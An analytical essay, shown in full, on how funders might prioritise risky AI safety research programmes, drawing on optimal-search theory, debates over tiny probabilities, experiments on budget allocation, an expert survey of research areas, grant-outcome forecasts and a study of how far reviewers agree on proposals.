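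Weitzman gives every box a reservation price, which is the reward that the searcher would already need to have in hand for opening the box to be just barely not worth the cost. If x is the unknown reward, c the cost and z the reservation price, then without discounting

c = the expected value of max(x − z, 0).

The searcher should open the box with the highest z first and stop once the best reward so far exceeds the z of every closed box. If a box contains a reward R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes p(R − z) = c, so z = R − c/p.

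Here are two invented projects:

| | Long shot | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Success odds | 5% | 60% |
| Payoff | 100 | 30 |
| Expected gain if tried alone | 4 | 17 |
| Reservation price | 80 | 28.3 |

The long shot should come first, even though the safer project is worth more than four times as much on its own. If the long shot succeeds, the funder has 100 and doesn't need the safer project. Even if the safer project succeeds, the long shot is worth trying, because it offers a 5% chance of improving the result by 70, an expected gain of 3.5 for a cost of 1.

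The order of the projects matters very little in this case. Starting with the long shot gives an expected total of 20.15, and starting with the safer project gives 20.10, provided the funder then tries the long shot whether or not the safer project succeeds. Stopping as soon as the safer project succeeds lowers the expected total to 18.6, so abandoning the long shot because another project has worked is a much bigger mistake than choosing the wrong order.

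In Weitzman's own example, it is slightly better to start with the technology that looks worse. The safer technology costs less to develop, arrives sooner, and has a higher expected reward with less variance. Alone, it is worth 55.5, while the riskier one is worth 19.7 and has an 80% chance of being useless. But starting with the riskier one raises the expected total from 55.9 to 56.3, because the searcher can still try the safer one after a poor result and can stop after a very good one. Weitzman concludes that unlikely projects with high payoffs "should be prime candidates for early investigation".

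When every success is worth the same, the best order is simply by success odds per dollar.

If there is time for only one attempt, there is no longer a reason to start with the long shot, because its expected gain is 4 and the safer project's is 17. Weitzman notes that a binding deadline generally moves the best policy towards less risky options. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years therefore has less reason to begin with a long shot than someone who expects it in twenty.

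Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything in it at once, whereas a funder can usually pay for research a year at a time and back out. The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, extends Weitzman's idea to options whose value becomes clear in stages. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains a programme's index as the guaranteed reward that would leave the funder indifferent between taking it now and paying for at least one more stage. If the options are independent and only the chosen one changes, always picking the option with the highest index is the best policy.

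In the example of the empty years, suppose each year costs 1 and a milestone worth 40 would end the search. The programme's index starts at 30 and falls to 22 after one empty year, 6 after two and −26 after three. So if a rival has already produced a result worth 25 for the same purpose, this programme should get at most one year of funding. Without a rival, it should get up to three, as before.

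A funder who ranks grants only by how much each would improve on the best result so far can fund them in the wrong order. In one of Scully and Terenin's examples, the searcher already has 10. One box has a 50% chance of containing 14, another has a 20% chance of containing 18, and each costs 1 to open. The first offers the larger immediate gain (1, compared with 0.6), but the second has the higher index, and starting with it gives an expected value of 11.4 after costs, instead of 11.3. They note that in other cases the loss from looking only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

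### When one failure is evidence about the rest

Both rules require the options to be independent, because they score each one without considering results from the others. When one programme fails in the family that relies on AI work being much easier to check than to do, the chance that this shared assumption is true falls from 50% to 17%, and the odds of success for every other programme in the family fall from 40% to 13%. A funder still using the original scores would keep funding the whole family.

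Correlation can also be a reason to try something early. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things equal, a searcher should first open a box whose reward is highly correlated with the rewards in other boxes, because it reveals something about them. A cheap test of the shared assumption could be worth more than any single programme, even though it would produce no safeguard.

Weitzman doubted that anyone could turn this into a simple rule, and later results are mixed. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search. For arbitrary correlations, computer scientists have mostly studied a version in which the searcher tries to minimise the total cost of the search and the chosen option. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019), in *Pandora's Box with Correlations*,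 found a method that costs at most 9.22 times as much as the best strategy that fixes its order in advance. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, reduced this to 4.43 by recalculating the reservation prices after each box. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, reached 4, which no fast algorithm can beat unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

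A funder wants the best result after costs, though, and for that version of the problem Chawla and colleagues proved that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. Their proof concerns only the worst possible pattern of correlations over a large number of boxes. *Markovian Pandora's box* (2025) gives an efficient way to find the exact optimum when the correlations have a particular structure, and a funder with five programmes could check every plan by brute force if it knew the correlations. Funders usually don't know them, so the most useful lesson from this work is probably to recalculate the odds of related programmes after each failure.

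Funders also tend to decide in rounds, which breaks the simple rule even for independent projects. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which opening a round costs 10 and each project costs 1 more. One project has a 10% chance of paying 100, and the other is certain to pay 9. Funded alone, the first would lose 1 on average and the second would lose 2. Together they produce an expected best result of 18.1 for a cost of 12. So a long shot that doesn't justify its own round may be worth funding alongside a safe project that serves as the fallback.

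### Pausing, restarting and paying in stages

Closing a programme can destroy its option value, which is the value to a funder of being able to continue, expand or restart the programme after learning more.

Suppose a funder could keep two people working on an unpromising theory for three years at $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million in total. There is a 10% chance that a discovery in that time will make the theory worth pursuing at full scale. If the funder closes the programme now, rebuilding it would cost an extra $6 million. Keeping the two people saves an expected $600,000, which is less than the $1.5 million it costs, so the funder should let them go. But if rebuilding would take too long to be useful, and the revived programme would be worth $20 million after its costs, keeping them is worth an expected $2 million and the funder should do so.

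The option-value argument for continuing a programme is easy to abuse because someone can make it every time the grant comes up for renewal. It carries weight only if the funder can name a result that would lead it to expand the programme, and if that result has a reasonable chance of occurring. Unspent money also has option value, since the funder can use it later for whatever looks best then. If the researchers have time to write up what they tried and why it failed, some of the programme's value survives closure at little cost.

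Staged grants let a funder learn more about a programme before committing most of the money. Suppose a programme would cost $10 million and has a 20% chance of being tractable. A tractable programme reaches its aim half the time, and the aim is worth $80 million. Funding the whole programme at once costs $10 million for an expected benefit of $8 million. If the first $1 million instead pays for a pilot that shows whether the programme is tractable, and the funder stops when it isn't, there is only a 20% chance of spending the other $9 million. The expected cost falls to $2.8 million while the odds of success and the expected benefit stay the same, so the programme becomes worth starting.

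This gain shrinks if the pilot misclassifies programmes. If half of the intractable programmes pass along with the tractable ones, the net benefit falls from $5.2 million to $1.6 million. If the pilot instead stops every intractable programme but also half of the tractable ones, the net benefit falls to $2.1 million.

Milestones have other drawbacks that this arithmetic leaves out. Researchers who must show results within a year will choose problems that yield them that quickly, and good people may turn down a job that could end at the next review. Each stage also takes up grantmakers' scarce time. Milestones therefore suit engineering better than theory. Government programmes that back risky technology often use them, and ARPA-E, a US agency for speculative energy research, can end a project that misses them. For something like agent foundations, a fixed grant of several years followed by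 one serious review may be better than yearly tests that even a tractable programme would usually fail.

### Very small chances

Some funders think most of their grants should fail. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the case for hits-based giving in 2016 and was willing to back work with more than a 90% chance of failure. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, and a single donor, Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He also argued that philanthropists are unusually well placed to take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide public.

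Like the MATS grant, these are known successes, so they are weak evidence about the average long shot. A hits-based funder will also find it hard to learn from its own record. If each of twenty independent grants has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. If the true odds are only 1%, the chance is 82%. So twenty failures are only 2.3 times as likely when the funder has overestimated the odds fivefold as when its estimate is right.

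Evidence about a particular programme still matters. It may be right to start a programme with a 5% chance of success and to close it three years later, when the chance has fallen to 0.5%.

Taken far enough, the same reasoning leads to conclusions that many people reject. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either save one person from malaria with certainty or fund speculative research that has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, a large enough prize, even a finite one, makes the gamble better.

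Wilkinson defends fanaticism mainly because the alternatives also have strange consequences. For example, someone who rejects it may have to know how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt before ranking two charities today. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

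*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to find a satisfactory way to treat small chances of huge rewards. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks reasonable, but after 50,000 trades the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse some trade that multiplies the prize enormously for a tiny loss of probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. But accepting every trade conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and it means preferring any chance of an infinite reward to any finite certainty.

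Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks people can keep the ordinary view that tiny chances don't deserve unlimited weight, because the most general objections to it are also problems for fanatics, who reject it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, prefers the middle position that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism.

Tarsney's more useful point for funders is that real decisions hardly ever look like the devil's last ticket. Without a particular grant, humanity still has some middling chance of survival, perhaps 30%, and the grant might raise it to 30.00001%. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of adding ten percentage points would raise humanity's chance of survival by as much as a grant certain to add 0.00001 points, so a funder who cares only about outcomes has no reason to treat the two differently.

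Even fanaticism wouldn't justify continuing a programme with hopeless odds. Two programmes that both aim to prevent extinction protect the same enormous future, so its size doesn't affect the choice between them. Like background risk, the dispute over fanaticism matters mainly when a donor compares AI safety with something like malaria nets.

Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance by thinking about a research proposal, yet the expected value differs a thousandfold between them. A funder can reasonably ignore such estimates without taking a side on fanaticism, and ask instead for a specific account of how the money would lead to success.

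### Wanting to make a difference

Many people avoid long shots because they want to be fairly sure that their own money achieves something, not because tiny probabilities themselves worry them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that anyone with this attitude should avoid work on extinction risk, because the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is minuscule. Greaves distinguished this attitude from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns how well the world goes rather than who deserves the credit.

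*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this desire can conflict with benevolence, and shows that it can lead people to reject an option that is better by every reasonable standard. As an invented example, suppose the world will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and an action would change the 100 to 1 and the 0 to 101. Taking it replaces an even chance of 0 or 100 with an even chance of 1 or 101, which is an improvement. But the action has a 50% chance of making things 99 units worse, so someone who is averse to risk about their own effect may refuse to take it.

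Greaves and colleagues also show that such people can defeat their own purposes as a group. Suppose 10,000 donors each choose between producing 1 unit of good for certain and an independent 1% chance of producing 200. If they all choose the certain unit, they produce 10,000 units. If they all choose the 1% chance, about 99% of them will achieve nothing, but together they will produce about 20,000 units, and almost certainly more than 10,000.

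*Better difference-making views* replies that people can keep a version of the attitude without these problems. One proposal is to compare the best outcome of acting with the best outcome of not acting, the next best with the next best, and so on, whatever circumstances produce them. In the invented case, this compares 101 with 100 and 1 with 0, so the action looks like a sure gain of 1. This fixes the first problem but loses much of the attitude's appeal, because the person no longer asks what their own action changed.

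A funder can have good practical reasons to want visible successes. Donors and staff may leave after ten failures in a row, and a funder should count that risk against backing a long shot. But a grantmaker's personal wish not to have wasted money is a poor guide to whether to start or stop a programme. Like the fear of a wasted career that Cotton-Barratt described, it discourages people from starting long shots. It can also make a running programme hard to stop, because closing it confirms that the money achieved nothing, while continuing for another year leaves a chance that the money will prove useful.

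## Experiments on how people divide a budget among risks

Psychologists have tested how people spend money or effort on uncertain outcomes in problems that have a right answer. People put too little into the options with the worst odds in some experiments and too much in others.

### Three risks and $100 million

Elga and colleagues asked people in the United States to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each problem described three independent disasters, how likely each one was, and how far that chance would fall if participants spent their whole $100 million budget on preventing it. Participants then divided the money to maximise the chance that no disaster would happen. Each person solved six of 120 problems, whose best answers varied widely. The first experiment's sample was the 783 people who finished and passed an attention check. A second experiment, with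 new wording, added 1,289 people, for a total of 2,072.

Participants spread the money too evenly. The paper measures this with entropy, which here runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to 1.10, when all three get the same. The best answers averaged 0.83, roughly the entropy of a 68/22/10 split. The participants' figure was 1.03, roughly that of a 50/30/20 split. This probably overstates how evenly individuals divided the money, because the comparison seems to use the average split for each problem. If half the participants put everything on one risk and the other half put everything on another, the average would be an even split between the two.

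Elga and colleagues fitted a rule in which a risk's share of the budget rises with its addressability and falls with its survival probability. Participants' choices gave weights of 2.39 on addressability and 0.97 on survival probability, compared with 2.98 and 3.63 for the best answers. So people responded to addressability about four-fifths as strongly as they should have, but to survival probability only about a quarter as strongly.

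In the earlier example of three risks with survival probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, this rule predicts that people would give them about 35%, 48% and 16% of the budget, instead of the optimal 75%, 25% and 0%. The chance of surviving all three would rise from 8% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for the optimal split, so people would get about four-fifths of the possible gain.

The second experiment tested whether the arithmetic was the obstacle. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster with and without the full budget. Another group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, such as 2 for an increase from 20% to 40%. Ranking risks by this factor gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio s/a, so participants could see which risk should get the most money without doing any calculation.

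It didn't help. The weight on survival fell to 0.34 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, and the correlation between people's average splits and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both. If anything, then, people did slightly worse. The factor also seems to have confused them, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. (One of the paper's tests for an effect of wording could not have found any. It compares average shares, and three shares that add up to 100% always average a third.)

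### Fixing the worst problem first

Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found that people care too much about the worst odds. In their nine experiments, with 3,653 participants, success required two independent events to occur. Suppose their chances are 20% and 40%. Adding either 15 percentage points to the first or 30 to the second raises the overall chance of success to 14%, so people should be indifferent between the two.

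In the first study, 252 people decided whether to do some tedious typing to improve their chance of a small bonus. They agreed 59% of the time when the typing would raise the chance of the less likely event, and 49% of the time when it would raise the chance of the likelier one by an equivalent amount. In the second study, the increase for the likelier event was one to four points larger than an equivalent increase would have been, but people still worked more often to improve the less likely event, even though that was the worse option.

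Lewis and colleagues conclude that people judge an improvement mainly by what it does to the biggest obstacle. They found a similar tendency with cuts. When 229 people had to accept one of two equally damaging reductions, 59% chose to lower the chance of the likelier event. A funder that has to trim its budget might similarly protect the programme least likely to succeed at the expense of a more promising one that it needs just as much.

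The researchers had expected the opposite result, and they found hints of it among people who failed the attention checks, some of whom seem to have just picked the larger number of percentage points. The checks removed many people (the second study kept 248 of about 600), but seven of the nine studies still show the worst-first bias when everyone is included.

### Paying more to improve good odds

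When success depends on only one event, raising its chance from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%. But *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) reports that people are more willing to work or pay for the second improvement. In one study, 158 people could type to improve their chances of winning various prizes. For a $5 gift card, typing raised the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Across all the prizes, the odds that people agreed to type were about 3.5 times as high when they were already likely to win. The effect was smaller, about 1.5 times, when 422 people considered realistic decisions such as whether a company should pay for a lobbying campaign.

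Lewis and Simmons think people choose what they expect to feel good about afterwards. A cost feels justified after a success, even if it made no difference. When participants imagined buying extra raffle tickets that didn't affect whether they won, they rated the purchase 4.6 out of 7 if they had won and 3.2 if they had lost.

In a simple model of this bias, what people will pay is

(1 − w) × (the increase in expected value) + w × (the final expected value),

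where w is the weight they put on how things will probably turn out. If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, they will pay $2.60 to go from 80% to 90% but only $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%, although each improvement is worth $1.

A grantmaker with this bias would rather add ten percentage points to the chance of success of a programme that will probably succeed than do the same for a struggling programme with an equally valuable aim. However, the model also implies that a larger prize makes any improvement more attractive, and another of the studies confirmed this. People were more willing to work to raise their chance of a large bonus by five points than to raise their chance of a bonus a fifth of the size by 25 points. A long shot's poor odds would therefore make it less attractive to this grantmaker, but its valuable aim would make it more attractive.

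### Whether the findings conflict

The preference for improving good odds doesn't contradict the worst-first heuristic, because with a single event there is no other event with worse odds to improve first. This preference would also push people away from spending on risks that humanity will probably not survive, which is the direction Elga and colleagues observed.

The worst-first heuristic is harder to reconcile with the results of Elga and colleagues, who cite both earlier papers without discussing the difference. Their participants did favour the worse risk when everything else was equal, but not by enough. An experiment in which people must pick one of two improvements can't detect that mistake. Applying the fitted rule to pairs of risks shows where the two sets of results agree and where they don't:

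| Survival probability without money → with the whole budget | Best split | Split predicted by the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% → 45%, and 40% → 80% | 94/6 | 68/32 |
| 20% → 35%, and 40% → 70% | 50/50 | 38/62 |

In the first row, people lean towards the worse risk, as Lewis and colleagues would expect. In the second row, the two risks deserve equal amounts. The rule predicts that people will give more to the safer one, but Lewis and colleagues found that people favoured the worse one in choices like this. The figures are rough because the rule comes from problems with three risks, but the disagreement looks real.

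The task probably explains this, because being able to divide a budget encourages people to give something to every option, while choosing between two repairs draws their attention to the part in worse shape. Lewis and colleagues found some support for this in a study with 840 participants. When people chose which of two chances to improve, 64% improved the lower one. When others saw the same choice presented as two complete lotteries, only 50% picked the equivalent option. A better test would give the same people both a budget to divide and a pair of repairs to choose between.

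If this explanation is right, the bias depends on the kind of decision. A foundation dividing its annual budget among several risks is likely to spread the money too evenly, whereas a project manager deciding which of two essential components to rescue is likely to spend too much on the one in worse shape.

### What carries over to professional funders

The participants in Elga's experiments were lay people paid $3 for about 15 minutes' work, whereas a foundation can take weeks over a decision and use a spreadsheet. But the participants knew every probability exactly, while a funder has to estimate the probabilities and will make further errors.

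The problems also involved extreme risks. Vasco Grilo pointed out to Elga that the disasters in the paper's example have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving all three. Neglecting low survival probabilities is a serious mistake in that example, but much less serious when every risk is small.

The assumption of constant returns matters too. If returns grow with the square root of spending, the rule's predicted 35/48/16 split gives a 19.6% chance of surviving all the risks, compared with 20.4% for the best split. The participants' instructions described constant returns, so they did make a mistake. But spreading money may be a reasonable habit in real life, where returns usually diminish.

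Elga and colleagues want someone to repeat the experiments with policymakers, but nobody appears to have published a replication with them or other experts. In the closest study, Lewis and colleagues gave managers an imaginary project to build part of a self-driving car. The project needed both sensors and navigation software, and one was less likely than the other to be ready in time. Of the 67 managers in the analysis, 87% chose to improve the less likely component, although improving the other would have helped equally. That is a stronger bias than in any of the lay samples, but the study was small and no money depended on the answers.

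Officials also seem to respond too weakly to how much good a programme does. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government policymakers and members of the public to value programmes. Doubling a programme's impact raised the policymakers' valuation by only 33%, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The public responded about two-thirds as strongly. This suggests that professional experience reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. The study can't show how officials would handle risks that must all be survived, because its programmes did not depend on one another.

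Companies may also spread money too evenly. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) argue in *Corporate Capital Allocation* that this tendency helps explain why firms with several divisions use money from strong divisions to support weak ones. Earlier researchers had attributed these subsidies to conflicts between headquarters and divisional managers.

If people spread money over whatever options they see, how the options are listed will affect the result. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found such effects when people divided money among beneficiaries. A board that splits its budget evenly between pandemics, nuclear war and AI gives AI a third of the money. If the list instead replaces AI with separate lines for interpretability, scalable oversight and formal guarantees, an even split gives AI three-fifths, although the risks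 are the same.

### Showing funders whole allocations

Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers compare complete allocations instead of separate projects. Each option would show how much money goes to each risk and how far total risk would fall. In the three-risk example, a board might choose between an even split labelled "5.6 points" and a 75/25/0 split labelled "8.3 points", without having to work out how the projects combine.

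No one seems to have tested the proposal, but the earlier experiments offer some indirect evidence. Adding a label to separate projects is probably not enough. When Lewis and colleagues told 240 people how each improvement would change their overall chance of success, they were still five percentage points more likely to work for the weaker event. The bias disappeared only in the study where people chose between whole lotteries.

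Lewis and Simmons found something similar with single events. Their participants offered 45 cents more to improve a high chance of winning a prize than to improve a low one by the same amount. When the same people instead priced a ticket at each of the four probabilities, the gap implied by their prices was only 6 cents, too small to distinguish from chance. In both lines of research, people showed much less bias when they judged complete options than when they judged changes. However, the two lotteries in the study by Lewis and colleagues were equally good, so it can't show that judging complete options helps people spot the better one.

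In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, Toma and Bell found that policymakers became more sensitive to impact when they saw two programmes side by side or used a calculator that worked out the annual cost per person affected. Neither aid improved the decisions they later made without it, so funders would probably need to use one for every decision.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does part of this. Its recommenders see the full set of simulated grants before they finalise their judgements, but they don't see an estimate of total risk.

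Producing that estimate is the difficult part. Anyone who can calculate total risk for every allocation can also identify the best one, so the display is useful mainly when a board wants to weigh considerations that the model leaves out. The person who prepares the shortlist also has a lot of influence, because the board is unlikely to choose an allocation that isn't on it. A single label can hide serious disagreement about the odds. A funder could instead give each allocation a separate label based on each adviser's estimates, and check whether the same allocation comes out best for every adviser.

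## Forecasts, surveys and grant records as guides to the odds

A funder can estimate a programme's odds of success by asking experts and forecasters, or by looking at how earlier grants turned out. In AI safety, people began collecting such estimates only recently, and hardly anyone has checked them against results. Science agencies have much longer records, but these track a different kind of success.

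### A survey of 105 research areas

The broadest ranking of AI safety research comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents chose the fields they knew, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. "Importance" was agreement that resolving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" was agreement that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas where at least three people had rated each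 statement.

| Rank | Area | People rating importance | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 3 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
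| 32 | Debate | 10 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 10 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest, and the general theory of machine learning ranked last. The areas closest to agent foundations and formal guarantees were in the lower half.

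The tractability question is useful to a funder because it concerns an additional sum of money. But multiplying the tractability and importance ratings doesn't give an expected value, because tractability is about making progress and importance is about resolving the core challenges completely. $10 million might easily buy better tests for dangerous biological knowledge without resolving much. Because of the threshold for harm, an area that would prevent one $10 billion cyberattack can also score as highly as one that would prevent human extinction. The top score is only 4.6 times the bottom one, but the real returns could differ by far more.

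The order near the top is also fragile. If one more person had answered "neutral" to both questions about emerging abilities, that area would have dropped from first to joint ninth. O'Brien and colleagues say that 53 people are too few and that readers should treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

Different people rated different areas, too, and many were probably rating their own. The main invitation list consisted of researchers whose papers O'Brien and colleagues had used as examples of each area. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how far respondents favoured their own work. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but researchers usually believe their own field can make progress.

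(There is also a slip in the published list of the 15 most promising areas. It is meant to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 fall short on tractability, and two areas that qualify, ranked 16th and 19th, are missing.)

Some of the survey's average ratings conceal disagreement. The sharpest disagreement was over "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which is close to research on formal guarantees. Twelve people rated its tractability, with an average of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97. Answers spread evenly over the five options would have a variance of about 2, so the ratings must have clustered towards the two ends. Some respondents thought that $10 million would achieve a lot, and others thought it would achieve almost nothing. Respondents also disagreed about tracing the features and circuits inside neural networks, although they largely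 agreed that interpretability methods were worth testing and applying.

A funder who sees only the 3.33 will treat the area as mediocre, when it may be excellent or nearly worthless. The area is therefore a good candidate for a small grant to find out which side is right.

Other areas scored high on importance and low on tractability. Controlling who can access AI models got 4.75 and 2.75, and securing the software supply chain got 4.57 and 3.00. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, similarly describes many of the most important priorities as among the hardest to carry out, and shared tools and procedures as the most cost-effective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for security work of this kind. That may be right, but their question covered only one budget, so the scores don't show whether an area needs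 $100 million or wouldn't benefit from any amount of money.

### Forecasting what a grant would change

FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, took 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money on 31 July 2026. It forecast an outcome for each if donations covered none, part or all of the request.

The comparison with no donation is the important part. If a careful donor asks how likely a project is to succeed given a grant, the answer will be too optimistic, because the donor would only have made the grant after finding good signs. FutureSearch tries to isolate what the money itself would change. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* explains that the forecasts include indirect effects, such as how other funders may respond, so a forecast for no donation doesn't assume that the project gets no money from anyone else.

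Nobody can observe reduced risk directly, so FutureSearch forecast whether particular outsiders would rely on each project's new work by the end of 2028. They had to take a publicly documented action that was based on the work and required serious commitment. For the campaign group ControlAI, this meant 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States signing its statements. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, it meant two leading AI companies or government safety institutes documenting its tools in official evaluations.

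The last column of this table divides FutureSearch's gains by the size of the request:

| Proposal | Full request | Odds with no donation | Odds with full donation | Gain in points | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 18 |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 31 |
| Understanding Trust (agent theory) | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 76 |
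| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 5 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 200 |

Tarbell has the second-highest odds of the 18 proposals if fully funded, but a donation would barely change its odds. AI Safety Camp has the third-lowest odds and the largest gain per dollar. If these forecasts are even roughly right, ranking the proposals by their odds would be a poor way to choose between them.

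The forecasts also suggest diminishing returns. For 17 of the 18 proposals, the first part of the money buys more percentage points per dollar than the rest. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points, and its next $750,000 adds 16. This only weakly supports the curves economists assume, because the forecaster may have assumed them too.

The gains don't measure how much good each project would do, because the outcomes differ in value and FutureSearch chose how demanding to make each one. A target of 100 parliamentarians instead of 250 would have raised ControlAI's odds at every level of funding and might have shrunk the gain. FutureSearch notes in its rationale for Transluce that many companies and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, and that the main obstacle is getting two of them to name the tools in public. Transluce's odds therefore depend heavily on companies' publishing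 habits, which have little to do with whether its research works.

The deadline is also two years away, so nobody can yet say how accurate the forecasts are. A company with a tool to promote made them using automated web research, without contacting the applicants.

*How accurate are our predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) scores 743 forecasts that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers made when recommending grants across all its causes. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events the grantmakers thought 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.217. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

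The grantmakers' probabilities were accurate on average but didn't separate successes from failures very well, and ranking grants requires that separation. If 40% of grants succeed, someone who gives every grant a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing between them. The forecasts also covered only events that could be checked within a few years, such as whether a grantee would hire staff or publish a result. A grantmaker can predict these well and still have no special insight into whether the research will make superintelligent AI safer.

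*Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) proposes something similar for public science agencies. Reviewers would predict the probability and the value of each possible outcome, and the agency would later score their predictions. Separate predictions would avoid the ambiguity of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's value curves, which combine probability and value. But an agency can only score predictions about outcomes it eventually sees, and for a programme meant to prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s, those are mostly intermediate steps.

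### How far reviewers agree

When results will take too long, researchers can at least measure whether judges agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this with 135 AI safety proposals that one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote in response to 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal alone and four to discuss it.

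Before the discussions, researchers preferred the same proposal as a colleague 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, and afterwards researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

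Baig and colleagues tested AI models on the clearest cases, 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in these pairs 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so that result is only just distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

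This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which could not discuss the proposals with anyone. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the researchers who built the test agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which is closer to what a funder does when comparing unlike projects. It did badly on the other 18 pairs, apparently because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question.

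Agreement between reviewers doesn't directly measure their accuracy, and nobody has carried out these proposals to see which work. If two equally good judges make independent mistakes and each picks the better proposal with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean 62%, so near-random agreement doesn't prove that reviewers know nothing. But reviewers who share misconceptions can agree often and still be wrong, and these ten reviewers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

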